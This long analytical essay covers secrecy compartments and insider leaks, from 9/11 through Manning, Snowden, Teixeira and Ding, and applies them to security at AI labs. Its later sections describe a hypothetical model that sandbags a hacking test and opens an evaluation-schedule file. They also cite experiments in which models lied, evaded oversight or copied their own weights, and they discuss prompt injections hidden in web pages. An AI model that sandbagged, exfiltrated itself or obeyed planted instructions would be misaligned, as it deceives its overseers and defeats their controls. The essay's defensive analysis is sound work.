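Jane was trying to follow rules that FBI staff called "the wall". The wall began with the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978, which let a special court approve wiretaps on suspected foreign agents without the evidence of a crime that an ordinary criminal warrant requires. The government had to certify that the purpose of the wiretap was to gather foreign intelligence, which courts took to mean the primary purpose. Officials worried that if prosecutors steered an intelligence investigation, a judge might throw out the evidence or the special court might refuse the next wiretap.

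This worry led to written rules after the case of the CIA spy Aldrich Ames. After his arrest in 1994, a senior Justice Department lawyer feared that prosecutors' close contact with the FBI during the investigation had broken the law. In July 1995 the Attorney General issued procedures that limited prosecutors to giving advice in intelligence cases and made the FBI log its contacts with them. FBI field offices also needed higher approval to speak to local prosecutors. Mary Jo White, the chief federal prosecutor in Manhattan, warned in December 1995 that the arrangement was "inherently and in actuality very dangerous". In 2000 the special court also required the department to certify in writing that it had kept criminal and intelligence investigations apart.

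The wall did its damage mainly because people believed it was stricter than it was. The 1995 procedures dealt with contact between the FBI and prosecutors, but by 2001 FBI staff were using them to keep one FBI agent from working with another. The wall didn't require this in Mihdhar's case. The 9/11 Commission found that the FBI could have searched for him under the existing *Cole* case, and that the NSA had approved passing its information to the criminal agent. Jane misunderstood complicated rules, and she cited the FBI's own national security lawyers in an email to support her reading.

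The wall was meant to keep evidence usable in court, whereas compartments are meant to stop leaks. But the two look much the same to an analyst holding a report with a printed warning.

### How much compartments explain

The 9/11 Commission listed ten missed opportunities to disrupt the plot, and the first seven involve Mihdhar or Hazmi. Here is a rough sorting of those seven by what went wrong:

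| Missed opportunity | What kept the fact from moving | Did an access rule play a part? |
|---|---|---|
| January 2000: Mihdhar's visa | Somebody put the message on hold and nobody sent it | No |
| January 2000: tracking past Bangkok | Nobody took charge of the case | No |
| March 2000: Hazmi's flight | Nobody acted on the cable | No |
| January 2001: Khallad's identification | No translation, and internal reports closed to the FBI | Partly |
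| May 2001: review of the old cables | The reviewer was thinking about Malaysia | No |
| June 2001: the New York meeting | A warning on the NSA reports, an analyst who felt unable to speak, and questions nobody asked | Partly |
| August 2001: the search | A misreading of the wall, and a low priority | Partly |

By this count, access rules contributed to three of the seven failures, and in each of those three something simpler also went wrong. For example, the agent in the January 2001 interview might have learned about Khallad from a translation, regardless of the rules on internal reports.

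Many people could see the information, which also counts against blaming compartments. Between January and March 2000, some 50 to 60 people read at least one of six cables about the two men's travel, according to the CIA Office of Inspector General's *OIG Report on CIA Accountability With Respect to the 9/11 Attacks* (2005). They included FBI officers on assignment at the CIA. One FBI supervisor in the Bin Laden unit tried to read every incoming cable and found it too much for one person. His successor didn't think reading them all was part of his job, and another FBI agent in the unit picked out the interesting ones by their subject lines. These officers had access to the cables, but nobody had told them clearly what to look for or whom to tell.

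Compartments probably did further harm that the table can't show. Planning papers on al Qaeda reached the Pentagon's Joint Staff in a red zip-lock package that many generals and admirals lacked the clearances to open, so they couldn't suggest better military options. When Jane searched an intelligence database for Mihdhar, she found nothing about his visa because the CIA hadn't distributed its reports about tracking him. Years of working under need-to-know, which teaches people that keeping quiet is safer, may also have contributed to Dave's silence in New York.

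The 9/11 Commission gave two diagnoses in *How to Do It?*, its chapter on reorganizing the government. It first called "information sharing" too narrow a label, because in each case nobody had been in charge of drawing the facts together and assigning the work. It later argued that the cases all involved a system that required a demonstrated need to know. The evidence supports the first diagnosis better, since Dwight had already decided that the FBI needed to know about the visa and had written the message.

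Even a perfect exchange of facts might not have stopped the attacks. The Commission doubted that putting the two men on a watchlist would have been enough, since neither was a pilot and al Qaeda had coped when other recruits failed to get into the country. It thought arresting them in August 2001 could have derailed the plan. Agents could have held them on immigration violations or as witnesses in the *Cole* case. Both had used their real names in the United States, but investigators would still have needed luck to find them in under three weeks.

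### What critics of the Commission say

The CIA's inspector general agreed that the agency had shared information badly but put more of the blame on its managers. The review found no "silver bullet" that would have prevented the attacks. It attributed the failure to put the two men on the watchlist to overwork, unclear responsibilities and poor management, and recommended that an outside board examine the performance of senior officials. It thought the likely problem with Dwight's message was that the format was wrong or the text needed editing. But the note asking him to hold off, which the Justice Department's investigators described, suggests that a supervisor made the decision. Nobody has established which explanation is right.

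Some of those who had to answer the inspector general disputed the review. The CIA's *Joint Response to OIG Report* complained that the inspectors had used emails and cables selectively, and that respondents had at first been given ten days to reply to a report years in the making. George Tenet, the CIA director, and Cofer Black, who had run its Counterterrorist Center, told Congress that the FBI had known from the beginning that Khallad was in the photograph. The Commission rejected this claim after examining documents that the drafters of their testimony hadn't seen.

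Others suspect that the CIA kept the visa from the FBI on purpose. Mark Rossini, another FBI agent then assigned to the Bin Laden unit, said publicly years later that a CIA colleague had told him the matter wasn't the FBI's concern. Richard Clarke, the White House counterterrorism chief in 2001, suggested in 2011 that the CIA had hoped to recruit the two men as informants. Tenet, Black and another former officer called the suggestion reckless and wrong, and Clarke offered no document to support it. If he were right, compartments would deserve more blame than the table gives them, because officers would have deliberately used secrecy to keep another agency out.

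Richard Posner, a federal judge who reviewed the report for the *New York Times* in 2004, accepted much of its account but not its remedy. He thought surprise attacks are very hard to prevent because the important warnings stand out only afterward. He also thought the Commission's plan to centralize intelligence didn't follow from its own evidence. Putting one official over all the agencies might also lead them to think alike. The Commission had noticed that since the attacks officials had been passing along practically every reported threat, even to the president. More sharing gives the same few experts more reports to read, as the FBI supervisor who tried to read every cable found.

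### From need-to-know to need-to-share

The Commission argued that need-to-know wrongly assumes officials can tell in advance who will need a piece of information. It also thought the incentives were one-sided, because officials could face criminal, civil or administrative penalties for sharing too much but no punishment for sharing too little. It wanted agencies to replace their "need-to-know" culture with a "need-to-share" one.

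The Commission proposed that authors separate information from its sources and methods when first writing a report, and put the information in the most shareable form that was still meaningful. Other agencies could search this version. Anyone who needed more could request the details, and the system would grant or refuse the request under set rules and record who accessed them. A National Intelligence Director would set common standards for sharing across the agencies, and a National Counterterrorism Center would combine the intelligence on a suspect, assign tasks to each agency and follow the case to the end.

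Removing sources was already routine. Before 2001 the CIA put information that it could give to foreign governments in a section of a cable called a "tear line", and the name now covers any version of a secret report with the sources and methods taken out so that it can go to more people. For Mihdhar it might have read like this (the wording is invented):

> Khalid al-Mihdhar, a Saudi citizen and suspected al Qaeda member, holds a valid U.S. visa and has listed New York as his destination.

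Immigration officers could have acted on this without learning about the intercepted communications. But tearlines carry a risk even when the author removes every source. If officers had stopped Mihdhar at the airport, al Qaeda might have asked how they knew about him and changed the way it communicated. The CIA would also have had to write the tearline, and the visa appeared only in internal cables and a draft.

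Congress had already addressed the wall in October 2001, when it changed the law so that foreign intelligence had to be only "a significant purpose" of a wiretap. In November 2002 a special appeals court upheld new rules that let intelligence investigators and prosecutors work together. The Intelligence Reform and Terrorism Prevention Act of 2004 then created the Director of National Intelligence and the National Counterterrorism Center and ordered agencies to build an "Information Sharing Environment" for terrorism reports, according to the Center for Public Integrity. The Commission had wanted the director to control the intelligence budget and choose the nominees to lead the main agencies, but the director got less power than that, and the Pentagon kept much of its authority over the spy agencies it housed.

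The directors then wrote sharing into the rules. A 2008 directive told analysts to write for the widest useful audience, and a 2012 one set standards for tearlines. A 2009 directive covered "discovery", meaning learning that a report exists without necessarily seeing what it contains. It required agencies to list what they collected and produced in a form that authorized staff at other agencies could search, unless the director approved an exemption. Someone who found a relevant entry could request the report. The agency holding it was supposed to presume that an authorized person who asked needed to know, which reversed the usual burden of proof, and a refusal could go up to the director. With such a catalog, Jane might have seen that the CIA had reports on Mihdhar's travel, but she would still have had to search for them and request them.

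These changes made the agencies much better at sharing, but an attempted attack in December 2009 showed that they still lacked someone with a clear duty to follow up each lead. Umar Farouk Abdulmutallab, a Nigerian man, tried to blow up an airliner over Detroit with a bomb in his underwear, but the bomb failed to detonate properly. His father had warned the American embassy in Nigeria about him the month before. A White House review found that counterterrorism analysts had access to enough information to connect him to a developing plot, but nobody had put it together. State Department staff had also misspelled his name in a search and concluded that he had no U.S. visa. Critics later blamed the wider sharing for Chelsea Manning's leak, which the next section covers.

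### Three AI teams with partial warnings

RAND's scheme for passing summaries between compartments, described earlier, works when someone knows what to ask for. If three teams in separate compartments at an AI company had each seen one sign that a model was dangerous, and none knew that the others had seen anything, no team would know what to ask for.

The evaluation team keeps its test questions secret so they can't end up in the training data. It finds that version 7 of a model scores 41 percent on a test of hacking skill, down from 62 percent for version 6, although its other programming scores have risen. The team suspects a fault in the test. The training team keeps the company's training methods secret. It finds that a few hundred practice examples raise version 7's hacking ability far above version 6's, much faster than a model usually learns a new skill, and credits its technique.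 The security team limits access to its logs so insiders can't learn how it watches them. It sees that a copy of version 7, working as a coding assistant, opened a file it didn't need for its task, which contained the testing schedule. The team blames a badly set permission.

Each explanation is reasonable, but together the signs suggest that version 7 may recognize the test and deliberately do badly on it, which researchers call sandbagging.

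Some invented numbers show how much the company loses by keeping the signs apart. Suppose that one version in 100 has this problem, and that each sign appears in half of such versions but in only 5 percent of harmless ones. Suppose also that the signs are independent, so that one doesn't make another more likely except through the problem itself. Each sign then multiplies the odds of a problem by ten:

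| Signs known | Chance that the version has the problem |
|---|---|
| None | 1% |
| One | 9% |
| Two | 50% |
| All three | 91% |

Each team's evidence supports at most a 9 percent chance that the version is dangerous, while the company's combined evidence supports 91 percent. The company can't stop whenever one team sees a sign, because about 14 percent of harmless versions would show at least one of the three. Only 0.7 percent would show two or more. If the company tests 40 versions a year, stopping at one sign will produce about six false alarms annually, and waiting for two will produce one every three or four years. But half of the dangerous versions would show fewer than two signs, so the company needs a response that takes little effort for one sign and a serious response for two.

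The rule could work as follows:

1. A team that sees anything on an agreed list of signs files an entry in a shared register that day. The entry gives the model version, the date, the general kind of concern and a person to call, but no scores, methods or log extracts.
2. Managers can add a comment to an entry but can't delay or withdraw it.
3. One named officer, with a deputy, owns every entry. Within a day the officer asks the other teams whether anything about that version has surprised them, and also has the first team repeat its check.
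4. If another team reports a sign, the officer brings one representative from each team together within 24 hours, and the company holds back the version until they finish.
5. The representatives have standing permission to tell one another whatever bears on the model's behavior. The officer settles doubts on the spot and closes the case with written reasons.

The question in step 3 should be broad. The security team may not have thought the opened file worth an entry, but would probably mention it if asked about surprises. Under these rules, a supervisor couldn't have put Dwight's message on hold, and Dave would have had permission to speak in New York. The deadlines would also have ruled out a "routine" request with 30 days to respond.

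The officer still has to consider whether the signs share a cause. If the company had just installed new software that all three teams use, a single bug might explain all three signs, and the 91 percent would be far too high. The three representatives can check this quickly, while each team alone would have no reason to.

A company may also have its own version of the wall. Its lawyers may tell security staff not to discuss a log because it concerns an employee under investigation, or warn researchers not to write down worries that a court could later demand to see. Some of this advice will be sound, but staff who aren't sure how far it applies will tend to say nothing. The lawyers should put in writing beforehand exactly what the advice covers, and one of them should be available to answer questions the same day.

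Under this rule, a spy who read the register would learn which versions worry the company and roughly why. That might help the spy choose what to steal, but it wouldn't reveal how to train a model. If the officer and deputy come from the roughly 20 people in the earlier calculation who already see every compartment, the register doesn't increase the number of people with that access.

People learn more from the meetings than from the register. The training team's representative learns that the hidden test measures hacking and how version 7 did on it, and could unintentionally train later models to suit the test. He should hear which ability is in doubt but never see the questions. The company should send the same representatives each time. If ten meetings involve 30 different people, and a foreign service has a 1 percent chance of recruiting each of them, it has about a 26 percent chance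 of recruiting at least one person who knows something from other compartments. With the same three people at every meeting, the chance is about 3 percent.

If the company lets its models search internal files, a model that was hiding its abilities could also read the register and learn which signs had given it away. The company should keep the register and the notes from every meeting on machines that none of its models can reach.

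## Limiting what one insider can take: Manning and Snowden

After September 11, agencies gave more people access to more of their secrets. In early 2010 Chelsea Manning, an Army private in Iraq, copied roughly 740,000 records, and WikiLeaks, a website that publishes leaked documents, later put most of them online. Three years later Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, took a collection of documents whose size people still dispute. Both had passed vetting, so the remaining protection was a limit on how much one trusted person could access and take.

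### An ordinary login

Manning joined the Army in 2007 and trained as an intelligence analyst. Before she left for Iraq, she received a higher clearance that covered compartmented information and signed two nondisclosure agreements, according to the appeals court's opinion in *United States v. Manning* (FindLaw). In October 2009 she started work in a SCIF on a base east of Baghdad, where by all accounts she was very good at her job.

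Most of what Manning used was on SIPRNet, the Defense Department's network for information up to Secret. In the Pentagon's *Joint Statement for the Record* to the Senate, Takai and Ferguson (2011) compared it to a classified internet. SIPRNet linked about 2,000 locations and had between 400,000 and 500,000 users. Each organization chose what to show the rest of the network, and a user could search all of it at once.

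In her statement to the court-martial, *Statement in Support of Providence Inquiry*, Manning (2013) wrote that she had unlimited use of two databases of reports from the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan, and that her superiors expected analysts to look everywhere for information. In December 2009 an officer emailed her whole section a link to the State Department's diplomatic cables and told them to use the cables in their work. She could therefore reach nearly everything she later leaked with her own login.

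Manning first copied the war reports onto a disc, which she said was a backup for when the network failed, and kept the disc in the open. In January 2010 she took it to her quarters, and while on leave she sent the reports to WikiLeaks. Over the next three months she also sent about 700 assessments of Guantanamo prisoners and a video of an American helicopter crew killing a group of people in Baghdad, including two Reuters employees. She also copied about 250,000 cables, using a bulk-download program that the network's rules forbade.

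Manning said she wanted a public debate about the wars. She also said she told officers that Iraqi police had detained 15 people over a pamphlet that merely criticized the prime minister, and that the officers told her to drop it. She had an interest in presenting herself well, but the court's account of her access matches hers.

No safeguard caught Manning. WikiLeaks published one of the cables in February and the helicopter video in April, and nobody traced either leak to her. She lost her access to the SCIF on May 8 because of an altercation at work. Later that month she told Adrian Lamo, a hacker she had met online, what she had done. He reported her, and the Army had detained her by the end of May.

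A military judge acquitted Manning of aiding the enemy, the gravest charge, but convicted her under the Espionage Act and other laws and sentenced her to 35 years. President Obama commuted the sentence in January 2017, and the Army's appeals court upheld the convictions in May 2018, according to the Knight Institute's *United States v. Manning* (2018). Takai and Ferguson told senators that the leaks had endangered people who cooperated with the United States. At Manning's sentencing, the general who led the Pentagon's damage review said he knew of nobody who had died because of them.

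One of Manning's convictions was for exceeding her authorized access under the main federal computer-crime law. The appeals judges upheld it because she had used the forbidden program, and wrote that opening the same cables one click at a time would have raised a different issue. In 2021 the Supreme Court held that the law covers people who enter parts of a computer that are off limits to them, but not people who misuse files they are allowed to open. A company that leaves its training recipes open to all staff probably can't use this law against an employee who copies them.

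### Did sharing after 9/11 open the databases?

Critics of the 9/11 reforms had a good case about the cables, but a poor one about the war reports.

| What Manning copied | Did post-9/11 sharing put it within her reach? | Was it in a compartment? |
|---|---|---|
| About 250,000 cables | Yes | No |
| About 400,000 reports from Iraq | No, her own command collected them | No |
| About 90,000 reports from Afghanistan | Probably not | No |
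| About 700 Guantanamo assessments | Unclear | No |

The State Department set up its cable database in 2006 and connected it to SIPRNet, according to The Foreign Service Journal (2011). Patrick Kennedy of the State Department told a Senate hearing in March 2011 that the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies had asked for this and paid for it. SIPRNet dated from the mid-1990s. The war reports came from the military's reporting system for the two wars, and an analyst in Iraq would have needed them under any rules. Manning had also worked with the Afghan reports, because the Army had first planned to send her unit to Afghanistan.

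None of this material seems to have been in a compartment. SIPRNet carried nothing above Secret, and *Witness*, a page in the journalist Alexa O'Brien's archive of the trial, lists the war reports as Secret or lower. The cables carried a label that let anyone on the network read them and couldn't be combined with one limiting distribution. Manning said most of the cables weren't classified. But the labels weren't always right. Deccan Herald, relaying a *Washington Post* investigation, reported that confusion among users had put records of very sensitive talks with foreign leaders into the database.

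Manning held a clearance for compartmented information and worked in a room built for it. The compartments may have kept her from leaking that information, but she also chose what to send. She wrote that the cables were the only documents she released that she wasn't certain were harmless. Someone who thought that way might have left compartmented reports alone even if she could have copied them easily.

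The senators asked why an analyst in Iraq could read cables about Iceland. Kennedy answered that the State Department couldn't decide which private or lieutenant in each of 65 agencies needed which cable, so it left that decision to the receiving agency. The Defense Department put the cables on a network with, in the words of Takai and Ferguson, "little or no access controls". Each department could reasonably have thought that the other was responsible for enforcing need-to-know.

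Thomas Ferguson, a senior Pentagon intelligence official, told the hearing that the military had knowingly taken a risk so that people in a war zone could search everything and move files quickly between networks, including those of allies. Many agencies in the United States had blocked copying to removable devices for a decade or more. The Pentagon had also begun installing monitoring software in 2008, and about 40 percent of its systems in the continental United States had it when Manning was copying files. The software wasn't available in Iraq, where the computers were a mix of different systems.

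Senator Susan Collins (2011), in *Information Sharing in the Era of Wikileaks*, blamed an "astonishing lack of management and technical controls" and warned against a hasty retreat from sharing. The size of Manning's download supports her view. A person reading one cable a minute for eight hours a day would need more than 500 days to read 250,000. By the dates Manning gave, the download took 13 days, or about 19,000 cables a day. A limit of 500 a day would hardly have hindered an honest analyst, and it would have held Manning to 6,500 cables over those 13 days.

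A limit on how much an insider can copy only prevents bulk copying. The first cable Manning leaked, about a banking dispute between Iceland and both Britain and the Netherlands, was just over two pages long, so such a limit would not have stopped it.

Tighter access lists would have limited Manning less than one might expect. Takai and Ferguson wrote that new identity cards would let the Pentagon tie access to a person's role, which could keep a financial analyst out of intelligence files. But they conceded that a general intelligence analyst, which is what Manning was, would still need enormous amounts of data. An AI company also has people who need broad access, such as a researcher who compares results from every team. The company can't limit them to a short list of files, so it has to monitor how much they copy and where the copies go.

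### Why a system administrator stands outside need-to-know

Snowden worked for the CIA, then for Dell, which supplied contract staff to the NSA. In March 2013 he moved to another contractor, Booz Allen Hamilton, in Hawaii. For much of this time he was a system administrator, maintaining computer systems.

An access list on a computer is a file that the operating system enforces. An administrator has to install software, restore lost documents and repair accounts, so the system normally lets him open anything on the machine and change the list. Need-to-know hardly limits him, because he needs access to the server to do his job, and on most systems that access also lets him read the secrets stored there. Snowden told *The Guardian* in June 2013 that people in such jobs see far more than the average employee.

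Efforts to share information gave Snowden wider access. In his 2019 memoir, *Permanent Record*, he describes building a system in Hawaii that collected documents from across the intelligence agencies and showed each employee the ones they were cleared to see. Its server kept copies of the documents, and he writes that nearly all those he later gave to journalists were on it. The clearance checks couldn't restrain Snowden, because he ran the system.

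The NSA told Congress in 2014 that Snowden had also used a civilian colleague's login to reach material beyond his own permissions. Snowden denies stealing passwords.

Public arguments about the size of the leak often mix up four different counts:

| What is being counted | Figure | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Documents he "touched", meaning that he or his software reached them | About 1.7 million | Defense and intelligence officials, 2013 |
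| Documents he took | More than 1.5 million | House Intelligence Committee, 2016 |
| Documents he gave to journalists | 50,000 to 200,000 | Keith Alexander, then the NSA's director, 2013 |
| Documents that news organizations published | Perhaps a few thousand | No official count exists |

The second figure is the most disputed. Snowden told *Wired* in 2014 that he had taken far fewer than 1.7 million documents and had left traces so that investigators could distinguish the documents he copied from those he only opened. The published version of the House report omits much of the evidence behind its count. If the committee is right, he took at least 1.3 million documents that he never gave to journalists, and nobody has shown publicly what became of them. He says he gave nothing to Russia, where he has lived since June 2013. The uncertainty also shows a weakness in the safeguards, because an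 organization with reliable records could have said within days what was missing.

Unlike Manning's material, much of what Snowden took was compartmented. The published slides on PRISM, a program for collecting data from internet companies, carried the SI marking for intercepted communications. But most people at the NSA need access to SI, so that compartment was huge. The agency's narrower compartments may have protected their secrets better. Reporters who studied the NSA's efforts to weaken commercial encryption wrote that the documents described the program but didn't name the companies that had helped. The NSA kept facts like that in smaller compartments, perhaps on machines Snowden didn't manage.

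Press reports at the time suggested that security staff were looking for Snowden before the first article appeared on June 5, 2013, because he hadn't returned from medical leave. By then he was in Hong Kong. Prosecutors charged him under the Espionage Act that month, and he has never stood trial. The public debate that followed was mostly about surveillance and its oversight, which the next section covers.

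Several measures can restore some control over an administrator. The owners of a compartment can encrypt its files with keys that he doesn't hold, as RAND's fourth security level for insights requires, so that he can move and back up the files but can't read them. The company can send records of his actions to a machine that somebody else runs. It can also split the job so that whoever looks after the files can't change the access lists. These measures take skilled staff to run, and researchers who lose a key may lose their work.

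### What the reforms left undone

After Manning's arrest, the Pentagon first restricted removable media. By March 2011 it had disabled copying to discs and drives on about 88 percent of SIPRNet's computers. The rest could still copy for operational reasons, under controls such as requiring two people to operate designated machines together. The Pentagon also began issuing identity cards to all 500,000 users, so that each request for data would be linked to a named user.

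The State Department cut its database off from SIPRNet in November 2010, when WikiLeaks announced that it would soon publish the cables. The database stayed on the more restricted network for Top Secret information. Kennedy (2011), in *Information Sharing in the Era of WikiLeaks*, suggested a searchable catalog, much like the one the 9/11 Commission had recommended, that would show a cable's subject line but not its text. Manning could then have learned that the Iceland cable existed without gaining the ability to copy a quarter of a million others.

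In October 2011 President Obama signed Executive Order 13587, which required every agency with classified networks to run a program for detecting insider threats and created a national task force to help them. The task force's standards, which Obama issued in November 2012, required agencies to monitor users' activity on those networks. By the House committee's account, Snowden had started copying documents in the summer of 2012. As in Iraq, the safeguards were weakest far from headquarters. Reuters reported that the NSA's site in Hawaii hadn't installed the agency's latest anti-leak software because its connection was too slow.

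After Snowden, Alexander said the NSA would require two people for sensitive work by administrators and would replace about 90 percent of its roughly 1,000 system administrators with automation. Later auditors found a mixed record, there and elsewhere:

- In 2015 the Government Accountability Office, which audits agencies for Congress, looked at six parts of the Defense Department. All had started insider-threat programs, but only three had worked out what normal activity on their networks looked like, without which it is hard to recognize anything abnormal.
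- In 2016 the Defense Department's inspector general reported that the NSA had introduced two-person rules for its machine rooms but didn't consistently lock its server racks. It hadn't effectively reduced the number of people with special privileges, and its records of who had held them before the leak were unreliable.
- In 2017 the CIA reviewed the theft of its hacking tools by Joshua Schulte, a programmer there. Staff had shared administrators' passwords, the agency had no effective controls on removable media, and it hadn't compartmented most of its sensitive cyber weapons.

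The CIA didn't know about Schulte's theft until WikiLeaks published the tools, about a year after he took them, and its reviewers could only estimate that he took between 180 gigabytes and 34 terabytes. They said the agency might still not know if the thief had secretly given the material to a foreign state instead. In all these cases, the leaker or a publisher revealed the loss. A competent spy would keep the theft secret, so the public cases probably understate how often large-scale copying succeeds.

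### Teixeira: a test of the reforms

Jack Teixeira, a 21-year-old airman in the Massachusetts Air National Guard, held a Top Secret clearance with access to compartmented information because his job was to keep an intelligence unit's computer network running. Starting in 2022, he shared secrets, including reports on the war in Ukraine, with a group on Discord, a chat service popular with gamers. The government seems to have learned of the leak in April 2023, after the documents spread to other sites. The FBI arrested him within days, and in November 2024 a judge sentenced him to 15 years in prison.

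The monitoring that the reforms called for didn't stop Jack Teixeira, but people around him noticed what he was doing. According to prosecutors, colleagues saw him taking notes on intelligence in September 2022. The next month a supervisor ordered him to stop his "deep dives" into intelligence, and in January 2023 he was again seen reading material unrelated to his job. The Air Force's inspector general concluded that some members of his unit knew enough to alert security officials but deliberately didn't, because they feared the officials would overreact. The Air Force disciplined 15 people.

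The inspector general also criticized leaders' practice of inviting the unit's computer staff to weekly intelligence briefings so they would understand why the network mattered. The briefings made it harder to say that anyone there had no need to know. At Los Alamos, Feynman got much better work from his technicians by telling them what their calculations were for. The two cases differ mainly in how much detail the staff received. A technician can learn that the network supports pilots over Ukraine without hearing that day's reports.

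The inspectors found no controls on printing either, although Teixeira worked night shifts with very few people around. After the arrest, a Pentagon review told units to track their Top Secret documents more closely and look into detecting phones in secure rooms. Both steps are sensible, but neither would have made his supervisors report him. A company could require managers to report a second warning to its security staff, and protect them from blame if the employee's conduct turns out to be innocent.

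### Ding: three files a day

Linwei Ding joined Google as a software engineer in 2019 and worked on the systems that run its AI models. Between May 2022 and the spring of 2023, according to prosecutors, he copied more than 1,000 files to a personal account. The files described Google's AI chips and the software that makes thousands of them work together as one supercomputer. In the terms used earlier, the files were know-how rather than model weights, and he had access to them because his job required it.

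That year he discussed a senior post at a Chinese start-up, and he later founded his own. In early December 2023 Google noticed him uploading more files and questioned him. He told the company he had kept them only as evidence of his work, and signed a statement that he had deleted them. At the end of the month, Google learned that he had presented himself to investors in Beijing as the head of an AI company. Its staff searched the records of his earlier activity only after that, and found the uploads from 2022.

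Ding copied a thousand files over about eleven months, or roughly three a day. The 500-document limit that would have severely hampered Manning would not have hindered Ding, who had less to move and more time. The destination of the files distinguished his copying from ordinary work. Google had the record for as long as 19 months before anyone looked at it, so as soon as a company finds one unexplained transfer, it should search the person's whole history before accepting any assurance.

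The damage is hard to estimate because nobody has shown publicly that a Chinese company built anything with the files. Ding's lawyers argued that Google had protected the files poorly and that many of its employees could see them. The jury convicted him anyway, but Google's security staff had good reason to take the argument seriously.

### Two people and a narrow pipe

Among the controls AI companies have, dual authorization suits weights particularly well. It requires two people to approve an action, such as copying the weights to a new machine.

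Under the earlier invented assumption that a foreign service has a 1 percent chance of recruiting each person, if 20 people can each copy the weights alone, the service has about an 18 percent chance of recruiting at least one of them. If it needs two of the 20, the chance falls to about 1.7 percent. The computer should choose the second person at random, because a recruit who can pick his own partner will pick the other recruit. With random selection, he has only a 1 in 19 chance of being paired with the other recruit, and would probably have to explain an odd request to an honest colleague. The two-person rule fails if the second person approves requests without reading them, so a company should occasionally insert a false request and see whether anyone objects.

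Thiergart and colleagues combine dual authorization with a physical limit on outgoing data. In their draft, the model weights stay in "Weight Enclaves", sealed parts of an already isolated network. Each enclave is in one building and runs only approved code. The hardware at its boundary can't send data out faster than a fixed rate, so the limit holds even if a thief controls all the software inside. Transfers too large for that rate have to leave on an encrypted drive.

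The draft leaves the rate open. Here is how long a theft would take at several rates, for a one-terabyte file of weights and for a 50-kilobyte description of a training recipe, which is about 25 pages of text:

| Outgoing limit | One terabyte of weights | A 50-kilobyte recipe |
|---|---|---|
| 1 gigabit a second | 2.2 hours | Far under a second |
| 100 megabits a second | 22 hours | Far under a second |
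| 10 megabits a second | 9 days | Far under a second |
| 1 megabit a second | 93 days | 0.4 seconds |

At 1 megabit a second, the thief would need the whole connection for 93 days, and someone would notice that researchers were getting no answers. If he used only a tenth of the connection to stay hidden, he would need about two and a half years, and the model would be old by then. He could shorten this by compressing the weights, perhaps by half if he accepted a slightly worse copy, or by stealing from several enclaves at once.

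This limit could restrict researchers less than it seems to, because text takes little bandwidth. A token, the word fragment in which models write, is roughly four bytes, so one megabit a second carries about 31,000 tokens a second. If each conversation uses 50 tokens a second, some 600 people can use the model at once. That is enough for our lab of 500 researchers, but not if each of them runs several AI agents.

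A public product with 100,000 simultaneous conversations would require the cluster to send 160 megabits a second, and a thief with the whole connection could take the terabyte in about 14 hours. To get the full benefit of the limit, a company would have to keep its newest model internal for a while or sell a less valuable one. The limit would also hinder training across distant sites, which Thiergart and colleagues say may be infeasible. Their only suggestion, which is speculative, is to carry updates between sites on physical drives once a day.

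A rate limit that people could work with would not protect the recipe. The company has to rely on keeping compartments small, blocking transfers to unapproved destinations, and trusting the people who know the recipe.

### AI systems with a user's access

An AI agent, a model that uses files and software to carry out tasks by itself, often has the same access as the employee it works for, and sometimes more. Pistillo, Stix and colleagues argue in *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (2026) that the government should treat the models on its classified networks as insiders. Most of the government's insider-threat rules define an insider as a person, so a program that follows them closely may monitor an analyst but not the agent she uses.

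Pistillo and colleagues rely mainly on experiments in which some models, when put under pressure, lied, tried to disable oversight, or tried to copy what they believed were their own weights. They accept that these results don't show how models will behave in ordinary use, but still call the risk from AI "functionally indistinguishable" from the human one, which goes too far. Martin and Mercer (2025), in *I'm Sorry Dave*, apply the same definition of an insider to people and machines, but they think most of the known examples can be explained without an intention to deceive. They also warn that personnel security rests on limited evidence, so copying its methods guarantees little.

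AI models differ from people in ways that matter for compartments. A company can test a model thousands of times, record everything it does and give it a fresh start for each task, none of which it can do with Dr. Chen. But a company may also run thousands of copies of one model, and they all share the same flaws. The earlier calculation gave a spy service only a 10 percent chance of entering all five compartments because it assumed that each recruitment was independent. If copies of one model work in all five, and there is a 1 percent chance that an attacker has corrupted that model, then there is a 1 percent chance that the attacker reaches everything at once, and dividing the work doesn't reduce it. For the same reason, two copies of one model shouldn't count as two people for dual authorization. The second approver should be a person, or at least a model from a different developer.

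An assistant that serves the whole company can also end up in Snowden's position by accident. Suppose it can read every team's files so that it can answer anyone's questions. When Dr. Chen, who isn't in the ALPINE compartment, asks how the training recipe's savings vary with the data, the assistant can open the recipe and quote it to her. She hasn't broken any rule, and ALPINE's access list doesn't block the request, because it comes from the assistant's account.

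The remedy is to give the assistant no more access than the person asking, and less if the task needs less. *These startups are racing to make AI safe* (German, 2026) describes companies that build such systems for the government. Brian Raymond, a former CIA analyst who runs one of them, says that if every analyst's assistant has all of an agency's secrets, "compartmentalization goes out the window". In the systems German describes, the model is not trained on secrets. When an analyst asks a question, the software searches a library that holds only documents she is cleared to read, passes the relevant ones to the model, and often deletes the exchange afterward. An analyst who covers Iraq can't get answers about agents in China, because her library has no documents about them.

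The software has to check a user's permission before it searches. If the model reads a document and then decides whether to mention it, a clever question may draw out its contents. A library also holds copies of the documents it indexes, much like Snowden's server in Hawaii. Each compartment therefore needs its own library, with its own administrators and keys.

Agents add another risk because they act on what they read. Martin and Mercer mention covert prompts, which are instructions an outsider hides in material a model processes. A web page could tell an agent to send its files somewhere, and the agent might comply with no disloyal employee involved. An agent that reads material from outside the company should therefore not have both access to secrets and a way to send data out. Because an agent can open more files in an hour than Manning could read in a month, it should also have a limit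 on how many documents it can open for each task.

### Models trained on several compartments

Separate libraries don't protect secrets that a model has been trained on. A model trained on ALPINE's documents may repeat them to anyone who asks in the right way, and nobody can reliably find the weights that hold a particular fact or remove that fact afterward. According to German, the Pentagon has reportedly discussed training models on secret data, and the report drew immediate criticism.

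The cautious rule is that a model belongs to every compartment whose data it has learned from, and only people read into all of them may use it. In the lab from the earlier calculation, only the 20 people who see everything could use a model trained on all five compartments. The other 500 could not use it, even though they have access to some of the secrets it learned from.

The lab could instead start with a model trained on no secrets and train five copies, each on one compartment's data. Each team would have an assistant familiar with its own work, and a theft of one copy would expose only one compartment. But no copy could connect a failed experiment in one team to a puzzle it explains in another. Emily Harding, a former CIA analyst, described the dilemma to German: a model given enough information to be useful holds too much, and one given less can't do its job. To find such connections,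 the lab can train a model on all five compartments, let only the people who already have access to all five question it, and have them write the summaries for the teams.

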